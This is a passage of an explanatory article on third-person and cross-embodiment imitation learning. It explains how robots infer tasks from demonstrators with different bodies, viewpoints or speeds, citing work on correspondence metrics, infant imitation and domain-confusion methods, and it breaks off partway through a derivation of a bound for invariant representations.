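# Third-person and cross-embodiment imitation: inferring a task from a demonstrator with a different body, viewpoint or action space

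## What changes when the demonstrator is not like the learner?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent acquires a skill from examples of another agent performing it, so that nobody has to write down a formula for success. Usually the two agents are interchangeable. An operator steers a robot arm through a task, a computer stores every camera image together with every motor command, and the same arm later reproduces the behaviour. Third-person imitation gives up the shared point of view: the learner sees the task from outside, as a bystander would. Cross-embodiment imitation gives up the shared body. (An agent's embodiment is its shape, joints, sensors and available actions, together with its end-effector, the part at the end of the arm that touches things.)

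Human video is attractive mostly because it is easy to collect in quantity. Robot demonstrations need hardware, an operator and a prepared scene, whereas people can film their own hands all day. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) lists obstacles to training robots on such footage: the human hand differs from the robot's in shape and abilities, the camera is in a different position, the recording contains no robot commands, and images alone cannot fully determine contact forces.

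*XIRL* (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning; Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives a good running example, in which the task is to put five pens in a cup. A human hand will probably scoop up all five and drop them in together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to fetch them one at a time. Both finish the task, but the two recordings have little else in common. The researchers also recorded 93 videos of a longer version, in which the pens go into one cup and then into a second, using nine end-effectors. A bare hand took 10.8 seconds on average, a pair of tweezers 27.8 and a set of workshop clamps 38.1.

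### States, actions and rewards

A state is everything that matters about the situation at one moment: where the pens lie, where the cup stands, how the fingers bend. An action is a command the agent can issue, and the dynamics are the rule that fixes which state follows from a state and an action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state (or state and action) according to how well the task is going. Researchers bundle most of this into a Markov decision process, or MDP:

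$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \rho_0, \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r$ is the reward function, $\rho_0$ describes where episodes start, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for the policy that collects the most reward over time:

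$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) defines a domain as the tuple without $r$ and the discount factor. A domain therefore describes an agent and its surroundings, but not what the agent should achieve. In the paper, a task is only a label, such as "walking".

Imitation learning starts with $r$ missing and a demonstration in its place. The simplest technique, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstration as a table of questions and answers and trains the policy to output the recorded action in each recorded state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a detour and asks what reward the demonstrator might have been maximising. Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, write it as

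$$\mathrm{IRL}(\pi_E) = \arg\min_{r}\Big(\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]\Big)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy (the $E$ is for "expert") and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average. The bracket measures by how much the best possible policy would beat the demonstrator under a candidate reward, and the search looks for a reward under which nothing beats the demonstrator. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test trivially, so working algorithms need some further principle for choosing. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, call the problem ill-defined on the same grounds: many reward functions can explain one behaviour. The trouble is there even when demonstrator and learner are identical.

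When the states are camera images, comparing them pixel by pixel works very poorly, so most methods first use a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a short vector whose distance from other embeddings reflects meaningful differences between the images. In the pen example, a useful embedding would place an image of the hand releasing the last pen close to an image of the gripper doing the same.

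### Five gaps

Authors classify the differences between demonstrator and learner in various ways. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) divides them into dynamics, viewpoint and embodiment. *ImMimic* (2025), a method for training robots on human video, separates a visual gap from an action gap, which includes differences in joint limits, motion dynamics, body size and strategy. Formal notation doesn't help much. In the taxonomy of Burnwal and colleagues, a third-person viewpoint means $\mathcal{S}_E \neq \mathcal{S}_L$ (the $L$ is for the learner), and a different morphology means the same inequality plus two more, so the first inequality covers both a moved camera and a hand with three fewer fingers. It is useful to distinguish five gaps, because a method can close one and leave the others unchanged.

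| Gap | What differs in the pen example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | The camera films the same hand from above instead of from the side | The pens, the hand, its movements and their timing |
| Appearance | The pens are red instead of blue, or the table is dark | The layout, the body and every movement |
| Execution speed | The same hand takes twenty seconds instead of ten | The path of the hand and the order of the scenes |
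| Morphology and action space | A two-fingered gripper, with commands for moving the arm and closing the jaws, replaces the hand | The pens, the cup and the finished arrangement |
| Dynamics | The gripper's pads have worn smooth, so the usual closing command lets a pen slip | The gripper's shape, its list of commands and the camera's view |

A difference in viewpoint is, in theory, the mildest mismatch between demonstrator and learner. Kim and colleagues observe that two views of one agent performing a task correspond one to one at each moment, so in principle no information is lost. This assumes that the camera can see what matters. The survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes how head-worn cameras swing with every turn of the head and how hands and objects block the view, so the footage may never show the moment of contact.

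Changes in appearance on a single robot mostly belong to another subject. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) excludes changes of lighting or object colour on one robot from its definition of the embodiment gap. Appearance is harder to isolate when the bodies differ. One of the nine end-effectors in the pen videos is a thick ski glove, which changes what the fingers can do as well as how the hand looks. The average time with the glove was 20.0 seconds, against 10.8 for the bare hand.

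Whether a learner should copy the demonstrator's speed depends on the task. Kim and colleagues give the example of a child who imitates an adult's running without reaching the adult's pace, and it would be odd to call that a failure. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026), by contrast, treats human tempo as worth copying. Earlier methods for speeding up robots take their target speed from the robot's own data, while *EgoSpeedUp* investigates whether human video can provide an outside reference for how fast a task should be done.

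When morphology differs, the movement itself has to change. Domae and colleagues note that even when the goal remains "lift the cup", a different number of fingers can require a different grasp and a different pattern of contact. According to *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, a human hand also has far more ways to move than a gripper, so distinct hand motions can map to the same robot command, and some may have no workable robot version. *ImMimic* compares human motions with the corresponding robot motions on four tasks, and the motions of two grippers were slightly closer to the human ones than those of two dexterous hands. The grippers averaged 0.065 and 0.066 (lower is closer), and the hands 0.075 and 0.078. These differences are small and concern only motion, but they are some evidence against assuming that a robot that looks more like a human hand is a closer match.

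Dynamics can differ between two robots of the same make. Burnwal and colleagues list mechanical faults, a draining battery, surface friction and a heavier load among the causes. A robot with a low speed limit cannot match a fast one's state at each step, even though both accept the same commands.

Experiments rarely vary one gap at a time. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017), the paper that gave third-person imitation its name, used a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. Between demonstrator and learner, the camera angle changed by about 40 degrees, and the colour of the target and the length of the arm's segments also changed. Success in this experiment is evidence about a mild mixture of differences in viewpoint, appearance and morphology, not about viewpoint alone.

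### The formal problem and its missing piece

Stadie and colleagues also gave the problem its formal statement. Take two MDPs, $\mathcal{M}_E$ for the demonstrator and $\mathcal{M}_L$ for the learner. A set of traces, each a sequence of states,

$$\rho = \{(s_1, \ldots, s_n)\}$$

comes from a policy $\pi_E$ that acts optimally in $\mathcal{M}_E$ under an unknown reward $R_E$. The aim is a policy $\pi_L = f(\rho)$ that acts optimally in $\mathcal{M}_L$ with respect to the learner's reward $R_L$. The function $f$ stands for the entire learning method.

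This statement does not connect $R_E$ with $R_L$. If the two were unrelated, the learner could not infer anything about the policy it needs from any number of traces. Every method therefore has to supply a connection, explicitly or implicitly. A common form is $R_L(s) = R_E(g(s))$, where $g$ maps each learner state to a demonstrator state, and the method's success then depends on $g$. The learner generally cannot reuse the demonstrator's reward unchanged, because that reward takes the demonstrator's states as input. Kim and colleagues point out that even two humanoids of different build need different reward functions to produce "walking".

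In the video of the hand, the demonstrator may have wanted the pens in the cup, all five pens off the table at the same moment, or the fingers to follow a certain curve. Scooping is optimal under each of these rewards. The gripper can achieve the first, but under the second it would spend its training attempting something its two fingers may not be able to do.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ask whether a humanoid that imitates a cheetah should crawl, copying the gait, or walk in the same direction. They call cross-domain imitation under-defined because the problem does not determine an optimal policy for the learner. The learner's domain in their experiments came without a reward, so they had to choose how to score the learner themselves, and they used the components of the demonstrator's reward that transfer directly. A benchmark result in this field therefore depends on a prior decision about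 what the task was.

### Why the recording cannot simply be copied

Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021) observe in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations* that most imitation algorithms need demonstrations from the same MDP in which the learner will act.

One change is in how the images look. Adversarial imitation, a popular approach, trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's and rewards the learner for fooling it. If one set of images shows a hand on a pale table and the other a gripper on a dark one, the classifier can separate them by the table, and the learner cannot change the classifier's output by moving differently. Stadie and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained features from which a second classifier could not recover the domain. They also tried the naive alternative of training a policy on first-person data and applying it to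 the third-person agent. They report that this "fails miserably", even in toy simulations where the differences were at most a rotated camera, new colours and a slightly altered arm.

When the demonstrator has a different body, the learner has no actions to copy. A video of a hand contains no commands, and even if it did, commands for bending five fingers would not fit a robot controlled by arm displacements and a closing jaw. One workaround is to train an inverse dynamics model, which guesses the action that led from one state to the next, on an agent's own experience, but Zakka and colleagues object that such methods do not support transfer to a different body. Even when two robots both accept a command such as "move the gripper two centimetres left", Domae and colleagues warn that the same displacement may not produce the same physical behaviour on both.

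Timing is the subtlest problem. Suppose the reward compares the learner's image at each second with the demonstrator's image at that second. After 10.8 seconds an average bare hand has moved all five pens into the second cup, while the tweezers are less than two-fifths of the way through, so the tweezers get a lower reward even when they are working normally. Slowing the hand's video by a factor of about 2.6 would correct for the difference in speed, but not for the tweezers carrying one pen at a time. They must pass through a scene with two pens in the cup and three on the table, which never occurs when a hand drops all five together.

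Ignoring time altogether causes another problem, because different behaviours can visit the same states. Burnwal and colleagues describe a demonstrator that travels clockwise round a circle and a learner that travels anticlockwise. Both visit each state equally often, so a method that compares only visits cannot tell them apart. Nor could it distinguish emptying the cup one pen at a time from filling it. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* that matching individual frames fails to enforce order or steady progress. They instead rewarded the learner for covering the demonstration's frames in the right sequence. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with mistimed demonstrations, their method achieved an average normalised return of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method.

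### Inferring a reward or copying a policy

Some methods learn a reward from the demonstration and others learn a policy. In the reward method of Zakka and colleagues, a network scores each image by its distance, in an embedding, from images of the finished task, and the learner finds its own way of moving by reinforcement learning. A gripper therefore doesn't have to copy a scooping motion, and the same reward can be used to train a third body. This approach requires a great deal of trial and error, and flaws in the reward can mislead the learner. Burnwal and colleagues warn that when the reward concentrates on the late stages of putting a pen in a box, an agent can collect some of it by moving to the box without the pen.

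A method that outputs a policy gives a particular robot behaviour it can run without trial and error. *HumanEgo* (2026), for example, trains robot policies on first-person human video alone, for tasks that include serving a croissant and turning a crank through three full revolutions. Its comparison with five rival methods allowed each of them 30 minutes of video per task. Such a policy must specify how the robot's own body moves, which human data cannot show directly. One family of methods converts human motions into an action space that human and robot share. *LD4WAM* (2026), which takes a different approach, criticises that family for relying on tight alignment of viewpoint, speed and kinematics, and for failing with grippers or dexterous hands.

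Adversarial imitation sits between the two. During training, the classifier's output serves as a reward, but it keeps changing as the learner improves, and the researcher keeps the policy at the end. Franzmeyer and colleagues write the procedure as $\mathrm{RL} \circ \mathrm{IRL}(\pi_E)$, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning, although in practice the two run together and never produce an explicit reward for the demonstrator. Without one, it is harder to check afterwards whether the learner's goal was to put pens in a cup or something about the hand.

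## What counts as doing the same thing with a different body?

A gripper that puts five pens in a cup one at a time has copied a hand that scoops them in if the task was to fill the cup, but not if the task was to scoop. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn treat this as one case of a general problem shared by people, animals and machines, which they began to formalise in 1998. The demonstrator starts in some state and passes through a series of sub-goals. The learner must start in a corresponding state and find actions its own body can perform that take it through corresponding sub-goals.

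A sub-goal can be an action (the fingers close), a state (the hand is above the cup) or an effect (a pen has moved from the table to the cup). Nehaniv and Dautenhahn treat effects as part of the state, while later robot work uses "state" for the body's posture and "effect" for what happens to objects. The demonstrator need not intend the sub-goal. For example, an observer can describe bacteria following a gradient towards food in terms of goals, even though the bacteria intend nothing.

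Two people can match each other in more than one way. If the person facing you raises her left arm, you can raise your left arm too, or raise your right arm to mirror her. Two arms with different numbers of joints have no simple one-to-one match between their actions, so one movement may correspond to several, or several to one. The match may also be partial. A robot can copy a wave by matching shoulder and elbow angles without any correspondence for the legs, which it may not have. In Louis Herman's experiments, dolphins wiggled their pectoral fins when a person waved her forearms and raised their tails when she raised her legs. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, who cite these experiments, caution that perhaps only the experimenters recognised the correspondence.

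### Metric and granularity

Write $x$ for a state of the learner and $y$ for a state of the demonstrator, and let $a$ and $b$ be sequences of actions by the learner and the demonstrator respectively. A correspondence is a set $\Phi$ of matched states together with a set $\Psi$ of matched action sequences, such that

$$(x,y)\in\Phi \ \text{ and } \ (a,b)\in\Psi \;\Rightarrow\; (x\cdot a,\; y\cdot b)\in\Phi$$

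where $x\cdot a$ is the state the learner reaches from $x$ by performing $a$. In words, matched actions from matched states lead to matched states.

This condition rules out very little. Declare that every learner state matches every demonstrator state, and it holds automatically, although the resulting correspondence is useless. Most of the choosing therefore falls to an error measure $d$, usually called the metric. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn cut the demonstration into $k$ segments, with actions $b_i$ and resulting states $y_i$, and ask the learner to make

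$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i, b_i),\,(x_i, a_i)\big)$$

as small as possible. Somebody has to choose both $d$ and $k$. A metric that ignores states rewards the learner for matching actions, whatever comes of them, and a metric that ignores actions does the reverse. The number $k$ sets the granularity, or fineness, of the copy. With $k=1$ only the end result counts.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn use these settings to classify the kinds of copying that psychologists distinguish. For the pen task, the classification is roughly as follows.

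| What the metric compares | Granularity | Psychologists' term | A gripper that copies the hand in this sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Any | Mimicry | Opens and closes its jaws as the fingers do, whether or not a pen moves |
| Actions and states, with the demonstrator's presumed goals | Fine | Imitation | Scoops, and takes the pens through the same positions |
| States | Any | Emulation | Takes the pens through the same arrangements, by whatever movements |
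| States, with one presumed goal | Coarse | Goal emulation | Gets the pens into the cup by any route |

### Chess pieces that copy each other

A chessboard makes the effect of the metric easy to see. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Learning How to Do Things with Imitation*, ignore the game and treat each piece as an agent whose body is its rule of movement. One piece makes a series of moves, and another tries to follow from the same starting square. The learner is greedy: it picks whichever legal move brings it closest to the next sub-goal, and repeats this until it arrives or no single move brings it closer. If the sub-goal lies $u$ squares across and $v$ squares up, "closest" can refer to any of three distances:

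$$d_1 = |u|+|v| \qquad d_2 = \sqrt{u^2+v^2} \qquad d_\infty = \max(|u|,|v|)$$

Suppose a Queen slides three squares east and a King, which moves one square at a time in any direction, has to copy the move. Under $d_1$ the King starts at distance 3 from the Queen's final square. A step east reduces the distance to 2, while a step northeast leaves the King two squares across and one down from the target, which is still 3. So the King goes east three times, along the Queen's path. Under $d_\infty$ a step northeast leaves a distance of $\max(2,1)=2$, the same as a step east. The King may then go northeast, east and southeast, reaching the Queen's final square in three moves without touching either of the squares the Queen crossed. The straight route is only one of seven three-move routes that are equally good under this metric.

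Both Kings reach the destination, and each has a perfect score by its own metric. In the experiments, a King copying a longer route stayed near the Queen's trail under $d_1$. Under $d_\infty$ it strayed from the trail but still reached every sub-goal. Whether the King using $d_\infty$ did the same thing as the Queen depends on whether her route was part of the task.

The metric also affects how an observer ranks imperfect copies. In *Through the Looking-Glass with ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn score an attempt by the share of the distance to the target that the learner covers. A Bishop can't leave its colour, so its best copy of the Queen's move ends one square short and scores 67 per cent. A Knight that moves two squares east and one north scores 53 per cent. Both scores use the straight-line distance $d_2$. The Knight's move would score 33 per cent by $d_1$ and 67 per cent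 by $d_\infty$, the same as the Bishop's. These differences can disappear over a long run. When a Knight followed a Queen through a random walk of 2,100 moves, the metric made no difference to the Knight's overall success by this measure.

*Imitation With ALICE* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002) distinguishes three levels of granularity. At end-point level, the learner considers only the final square of the whole sequence. At trajectory level, it aims for the square where each of the demonstrator's moves ended, and at path level it also has to visit the squares in between. A finer granularity can override the metric. At path level, for example, the King's first sub-goal is the adjacent square to the east, so it moves straight there even under $d_\infty$.

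The right level depends on the activity. Most dance judges would mark down a pupil who reached the teacher's final spot by a different path or with different steps. When a robot paints a wall, the order of the brush strokes doesn't matter, and if it copied every arm movement while standing too far from the wall, it would paint nothing.

ALICE (Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondence between Embodiments) is a mechanism that makes up for the greedy rule's lack of foresight. A Knight can reach the Queen's square exactly by making two hops of two squares east and one north, and one hop of one square west and two south. In any order, however, at least one hop takes it further from the target, which the greedy rule doesn't allow. ALICE keeps a library that pairs each observed demonstrator action with sequences the learner can perform, and searches the learner's own past moves for more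 sequences with the same effect. The Knight had long periods of perfect scores with the library, while its performance stayed mediocre without it.

The researcher decides what ALICE should copy, and ALICE learns how to copy it under a given metric. Later researchers trained networks to map the states of one body to those of another.

Chess pieces have no posture, so to compare postures Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn used simulated arms with different numbers and lengths of segments in *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*. Their state metric is the average distance between matched joints when both arms share one workspace. The action metric applies the same calculation to changes in the joint angles, and the effect metric compares how far, and in which direction, the tips of the two arms moved. If one arm has three joints and the other six,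 the state metric uses only every second joint of the six-joint arm, because someone decided that those joints mattered. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) applied the idea to machine learning by using a distance between dissimilar arms as the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

### One demonstration, several solutions

An obvious way to avoid comparing bodies is to compare only what happens to the objects. JABBERWOCKY, the system that Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues describe in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, does this. A person moved a red, a green and a blue block around a 50-centimetre square surface, and sensors recorded the blocks' positions but not the arm's movements. The system extracted six critical points from 1,000 frames, each marking a change in a block's direction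 or orientation that exceeded a set threshold, and used them as sub-goals. It then had to match the demonstration with the red and green blocks starting in different places.

Let the person move a block from $X_E$ to $X'_E$, and let the learner's block start at $X_L$. Two of the possible effect metrics lead to these final positions:

$$\text{relative displacement: } X'_L = X_L + (X'_E - X_E) \qquad\qquad \text{absolute position: } X'_L = X'_E$$

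Under a third metric, relative position, the learner places the block so that the three blocks form a triangle with the same angles as in the demonstration. Suppose the person slides a block from the 10-centimetre mark to the 20-centimetre mark, and the learner's block starts at 30. A learner matching relative displacement pushes the block forward to 40, while one matching absolute position pushes it back to 20. All three metrics would give the same result if the learner's blocks started exactly where the person's did and were moved in the same order. There is a similar choice for orientation, between turning a block by the same angle and leaving it facing the same way as the person's, but the person in this demonstration didn't turn any blocks.

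The researchers ran the resulting plan on two simulated learners. One was an arm above the surface that picked up and carried the blocks. The other replaced the blocks with three small wheeled robots, which drove along the blocks' routes. In the run they report, the red block followed absolute position, the green one relative displacement and the blue one relative position, and the system matched these effects with both learners. The same plan worked for two very different bodies because it concerned only the blocks. Later rewards based on object motion are attractive for the same reason.

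Leaving the body out did not settle which effect the person wanted. The researchers supplied the metrics and the rule for choosing sub-goals themselves, and they acknowledge that there may be no single correct choice. Even with a fixed metric, some cases are awkward. If a block should move 10 centimetres to the right but the edge of the surface is closer than that, JABBERWOCKY pushes it as far as it will go, although for some tasks it would be better not to move it at all.

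### What infants copy

Human infants face a version of this choice. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, with five objects from his laboratory that no child could have seen before. One group watched an adult complete an act with each object, such as pulling a dumbbell-shaped toy apart or pressing a buzzer with a stick. Another group watched him try and fail three times. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down beside the button, and neither his face nor his words expressed failure. Two control groups saw neither the act nor the attempt. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object. The children who had seen only failures performed the acts the adult had intended.

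None of the metrics in the chess or block experiments would produce this behaviour. They all use the demonstrator's actual result as the target, so a learner that matched the end state would leave the dumbbell in one piece.

In Meltzoff's second experiment, children watched a mechanical device trace the same movements through space as the hand, and they did not produce the target acts. The movements alone were therefore not enough. This partly answers the objection that the failed attempts only drew the children's attention to the right parts of each object, and that the children discovered the rest by themselves. The answer is only partial because an unfamiliar machine may also hold a child's attention differently from a friendly adult. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions. He left open whether they think of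 mental states as the causes of behaviour.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, investigated when infants copy the means as well as the end. In an earlier study by Meltzoff, an adult switched on a light-box by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead, and a week later two-thirds of the infants did the same. Gergely and colleagues repeated this, but for some infants the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of 13 infants copied the head touch, compared with 21 per cent of 14 when her hands were occupied. All the infants also touched the box with their hands.

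Gergely and colleagues explain the difference by the adult's reasons for using her head. If she uses it although her hands are free, doing so must have some advantage. If she is holding a blanket, the blanket explains why she uses her head, and an infant with free hands can ignore that part of the action. A learner that reasoned this way would separate what the demonstrator wanted from what her circumstances forced on her, as cross-embodiment imitation requires. Twelve-month-olds later showed the same pattern in a task where a physical barrier restricted the adult's choice.

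But the percentages correspond to nine infants and three infants, and other researchers explain the difference without assuming that the infants reasoned. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a replication with two extra conditions. In one, two red smiley faces on the table considerably reduced copying when the adult's hands were free, although the faces had no bearing on why she used her head. In the other, infants had five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration, and copying when her hands were occupied rose to around 70 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that infants who are busy looking at a blanket pay less attention to what the adult does with her head. If the infants had been reasoning about constraints, more time with the blanket should, if anything, have made them copy less.

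Sperotto (2012), in *Rationality or Resonance*, describes another alternative, motor resonance, in which watching an action activates action plans the infant already has. What infants copy would then depend on the movements they already know, with no judgement about the adult's reasons. Neither of these accounts directly explains why Meltzoff's older children completed acts they had never seen, so the evidence that toddlers infer goals looks firmer than the evidence that 14-month-olds weigh up constraints. Psychologists still disagree about what infants are matching when they lean forward and touch a box, even though they can design their own controls.

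### Why more demonstrations may not help

Some of these ambiguities disappear with more data. If a person starts from two different layouts and the block ends at the 20-centimetre mark both times, the demonstrations match in absolute position but not in relative displacement. Alissandrakis and colleagues suggest repeated demonstrations for this reason, along with pointing and other signals that people use to mark what is important.

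However, repeated demonstrations help distinguish two possible objectives only if the demonstrator would behave differently under each. A thousand videos of scooping would not show whether the person cared about lifting all five pens at once or only about getting them into the cup. A researcher who scores the learner on the contents of the cup is assuming the second. That is probably correct, but the assumption comes from the researcher's knowledge of pens and cups, not from the videos. A second demonstrator who had the same aim but could not scoop, such as someone using tweezers, would provide the missing evidence.

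## Can a learner be trained to ignore which domain it is seeing?

In the chess and block experiments, a person had to choose the metric. Adversarial imitation learns a substitute for it: the classifier that the learner tries to fool, which researchers call the discriminator. Let $\mu_E(s)$ and $\mu_L(s)$ be how often the demonstrator and the learner visit state $s$, and let $c(s)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample of $s$ came from the demonstrator. Burnwal and colleagues derive the best possible discriminator and the reward that follows from it. For states alone, the formulas are

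$$c^*(s)=\frac{\mu_E(s)}{\mu_E(s)+\mu_L(s)} \qquad\qquad r(s)=\log\frac{c^*(s)}{1-c^*(s)}=\log\frac{\mu_E(s)}{\mu_L(s)}$$

The reward is positive in states the learner visits too rarely, negative in states it visits too often, and zero everywhere once the two agents behave alike.

This breaks down when a hand demonstrates and a gripper learns from images, because the hand's videos contain no image of the gripper. So $\mu_E$ is zero for every image the learner can produce, and the best discriminator outputs 0 whether the gripper is dropping pens into the cup or waving in the air. An imperfect discriminator tends to do the same, because telling a hand from a gripper is much easier to learn than telling good handling of pens from bad.

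### Training features against a second classifier

Stadie and colleagues started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a first-person method that Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, and split its discriminator in two. A small network, the feature extractor $F$, turns a 50-by-50-pixel image $o_t$ into features $\sigma_t = F(o_t)$, and an expert classifier $R$ predicts from those features whether the behaviour is expert. They then added a domain classifier $D$, which predicts from the same features whether the image came from the demonstrator's domain or the learner's.

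Ideally, the features would contain no information about the domain label $d$:

$$I(\sigma; d) = H(d) - H(d \mid \sigma) = 0$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the domain. If half the images come from each domain, $H(d)$ is 1 bit. Mutual information then ranges from 0 bits, when the features don't help predict the domain, to 1 bit, when they determine it.

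Stadie and colleagues did not impose this constraint directly. They used the domain classifier's errors as a stand-in, a technique known as domain confusion, and trained all three networks on one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}\big(R(\sigma_t,\sigma_{t+4}),\,c\big)}_{\mathcal{L}_R} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}\big(D(G(\sigma_t)),\,d\big)}_{\mathcal{L}_D}$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is small when a classifier gives a high probability to the right label, and the label $c$ records whether the footage shows an expert. The unusual ingredient is $G$, a gradient reversal layer. When the network processes an image, $G$ passes the features on unchanged. When the training algorithm works backwards through the network to decide how to adjust each weight, $G$ flips the sign of the correction. With step size $\eta$, the weights $\theta_F$ of the feature extractor therefore change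 by

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_R}{\partial \theta_F} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_D}{\partial \theta_F}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the domain loss computed without the flip. The domain classifier keeps getting better at spotting the domain, the extractor keeps changing its features to make that harder, and the same extractor also has to help the expert classifier. The weight $\lambda$ determines which of its two jobs matters more.

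The expert classifier receives a pair of frames four steps apart because a single image can be ambiguous. A point far from its target may be moving badly or may just have started far away. The domain classifier sees only one frame at a time, so the loss does nothing to hide a difference in speed between the two agents, which the expert classifier can detect from its pair.

After a round of classifier training, the learner acts in its own domain. The reward for each pair of frames is the probability that $R$ assigns to "expert", and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy. Footage of the new behaviour is then added to the training data as more non-expert examples. The method also needs recordings of a non-expert in the demonstrator's domain.

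### Three simulated tasks

The researchers tested this on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the first, a point had to move to a target in a plane, and the domains differed in target colour and camera angle. The second was the arm task described earlier. The cameras were about 40 degrees apart in both tasks, and in the arm task this difference turned a mostly grey background roughly 30 per cent black. The third task was to balance a pendulum, and the domains differed only in the pendulum's colour.

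Over five trials per task, the learners arrived at reasonable policies on all three tasks. Training was unstable at first, which Stadie and colleagues attribute to domain confusion "wreaking havoc" on the learned reward, but it later stabilized. Learners with first-person demonstrations did better, as expected, but the third-person learners were competitive with them. Removing domain confusion hurt performance on every task. Replacing the pair of frames with a single frame made only a marginal difference. No single gap length between the frames was best in every case, and when the gap was too long, the learner did worse than with a single frame.

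The weight $\lambda$ mattered more. If it was too low, learning was slow and the features still revealed the domain, and if it was too high, the extractor destroyed information that the expert classifier needed. The researchers could compare values of $\lambda$ using the true reward, which isn't available to someone who turns to imitation because there is no reward function.

They also varied the angle between the cameras. The final reward changed roughly linearly with the angle for the point and more erratically for the arm. When other researchers later tested the method, it succeeded at 30 degrees and failed at 180.

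Their most informative result is that the method stopped working when they also moved the pendulum's camera. They explain that without a target in the scene, the invariant features contained too little information. A target probably helps because an arm tip touching it looks similar from many angles. In the pendulum task, success depends on how far the pole leans, and moving the camera can change how that looks. So even the viewpoint gap, which in theory loses no information, can make the method fail if the features that reveal the viewpoint also reveal success.

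### Hiding the domain can hide the skill

Suppose the hand's videos are all successful and the gripper has only just begun to learn. Full cups then appear only in the hand's domain, which makes them a strong clue for the domain classifier. Gradient reversal therefore pushes the extractor to remove information about the cup's contents, which the reward should depend on. Every frame from the demonstrator's domain is labelled expert and every frame from the learner's is labelled non-expert, so the labels $c$ and $d$ are identical, and features with no information about one have no information about the other.

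This is why the method needs failures from the demonstrator's domain. Footage of a hand fumbling the pens gives the expert classifier failures from the same domain as the successes, so it can't use the domain to tell them apart. Somebody has to film these failures, because most collections of human demonstrations probably lack them.

Failures only reduce the conflict, though. Suppose half the frames in the demonstrator's domain are expert and none of the learner's are. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must answer "expert" equally often in both, say for a fraction $q$ of the frames. In the learner's domain all of these answers are wrong, so the error rate $\varepsilon_L$ is $q$. In the demonstrator's domain half the frames deserve the answer, so the error rate $\varepsilon_E$ is at least the difference between $q$ and one half. Together,

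$$\varepsilon_E + \varepsilon_L \;\ge\; \left|\tfrac{1}{2}-q\right| + q \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that made no mistakes on the hand's videos would have to label half of the gripper's frames as expert, although all of them are bad, and the gripper would be rewarded for those it mislabeled.

The bound changes as the learner improves. When half of the learner's frames are good, its proportions match the demonstrator's and the bound drops to zero. If the learner then does everything right while half the demonstrator's footage still shows failures, the bound rises back to one half, and perfectly invariant features make some of the good behaviour look bad.

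Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general bound of this kind for classifiers that have to work in a source domain $S$ and a target domain $T$. Let $Y$ stand for the distribution of labels in a domain and $Z$ for the distribution of features. If the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do, then

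$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2$$

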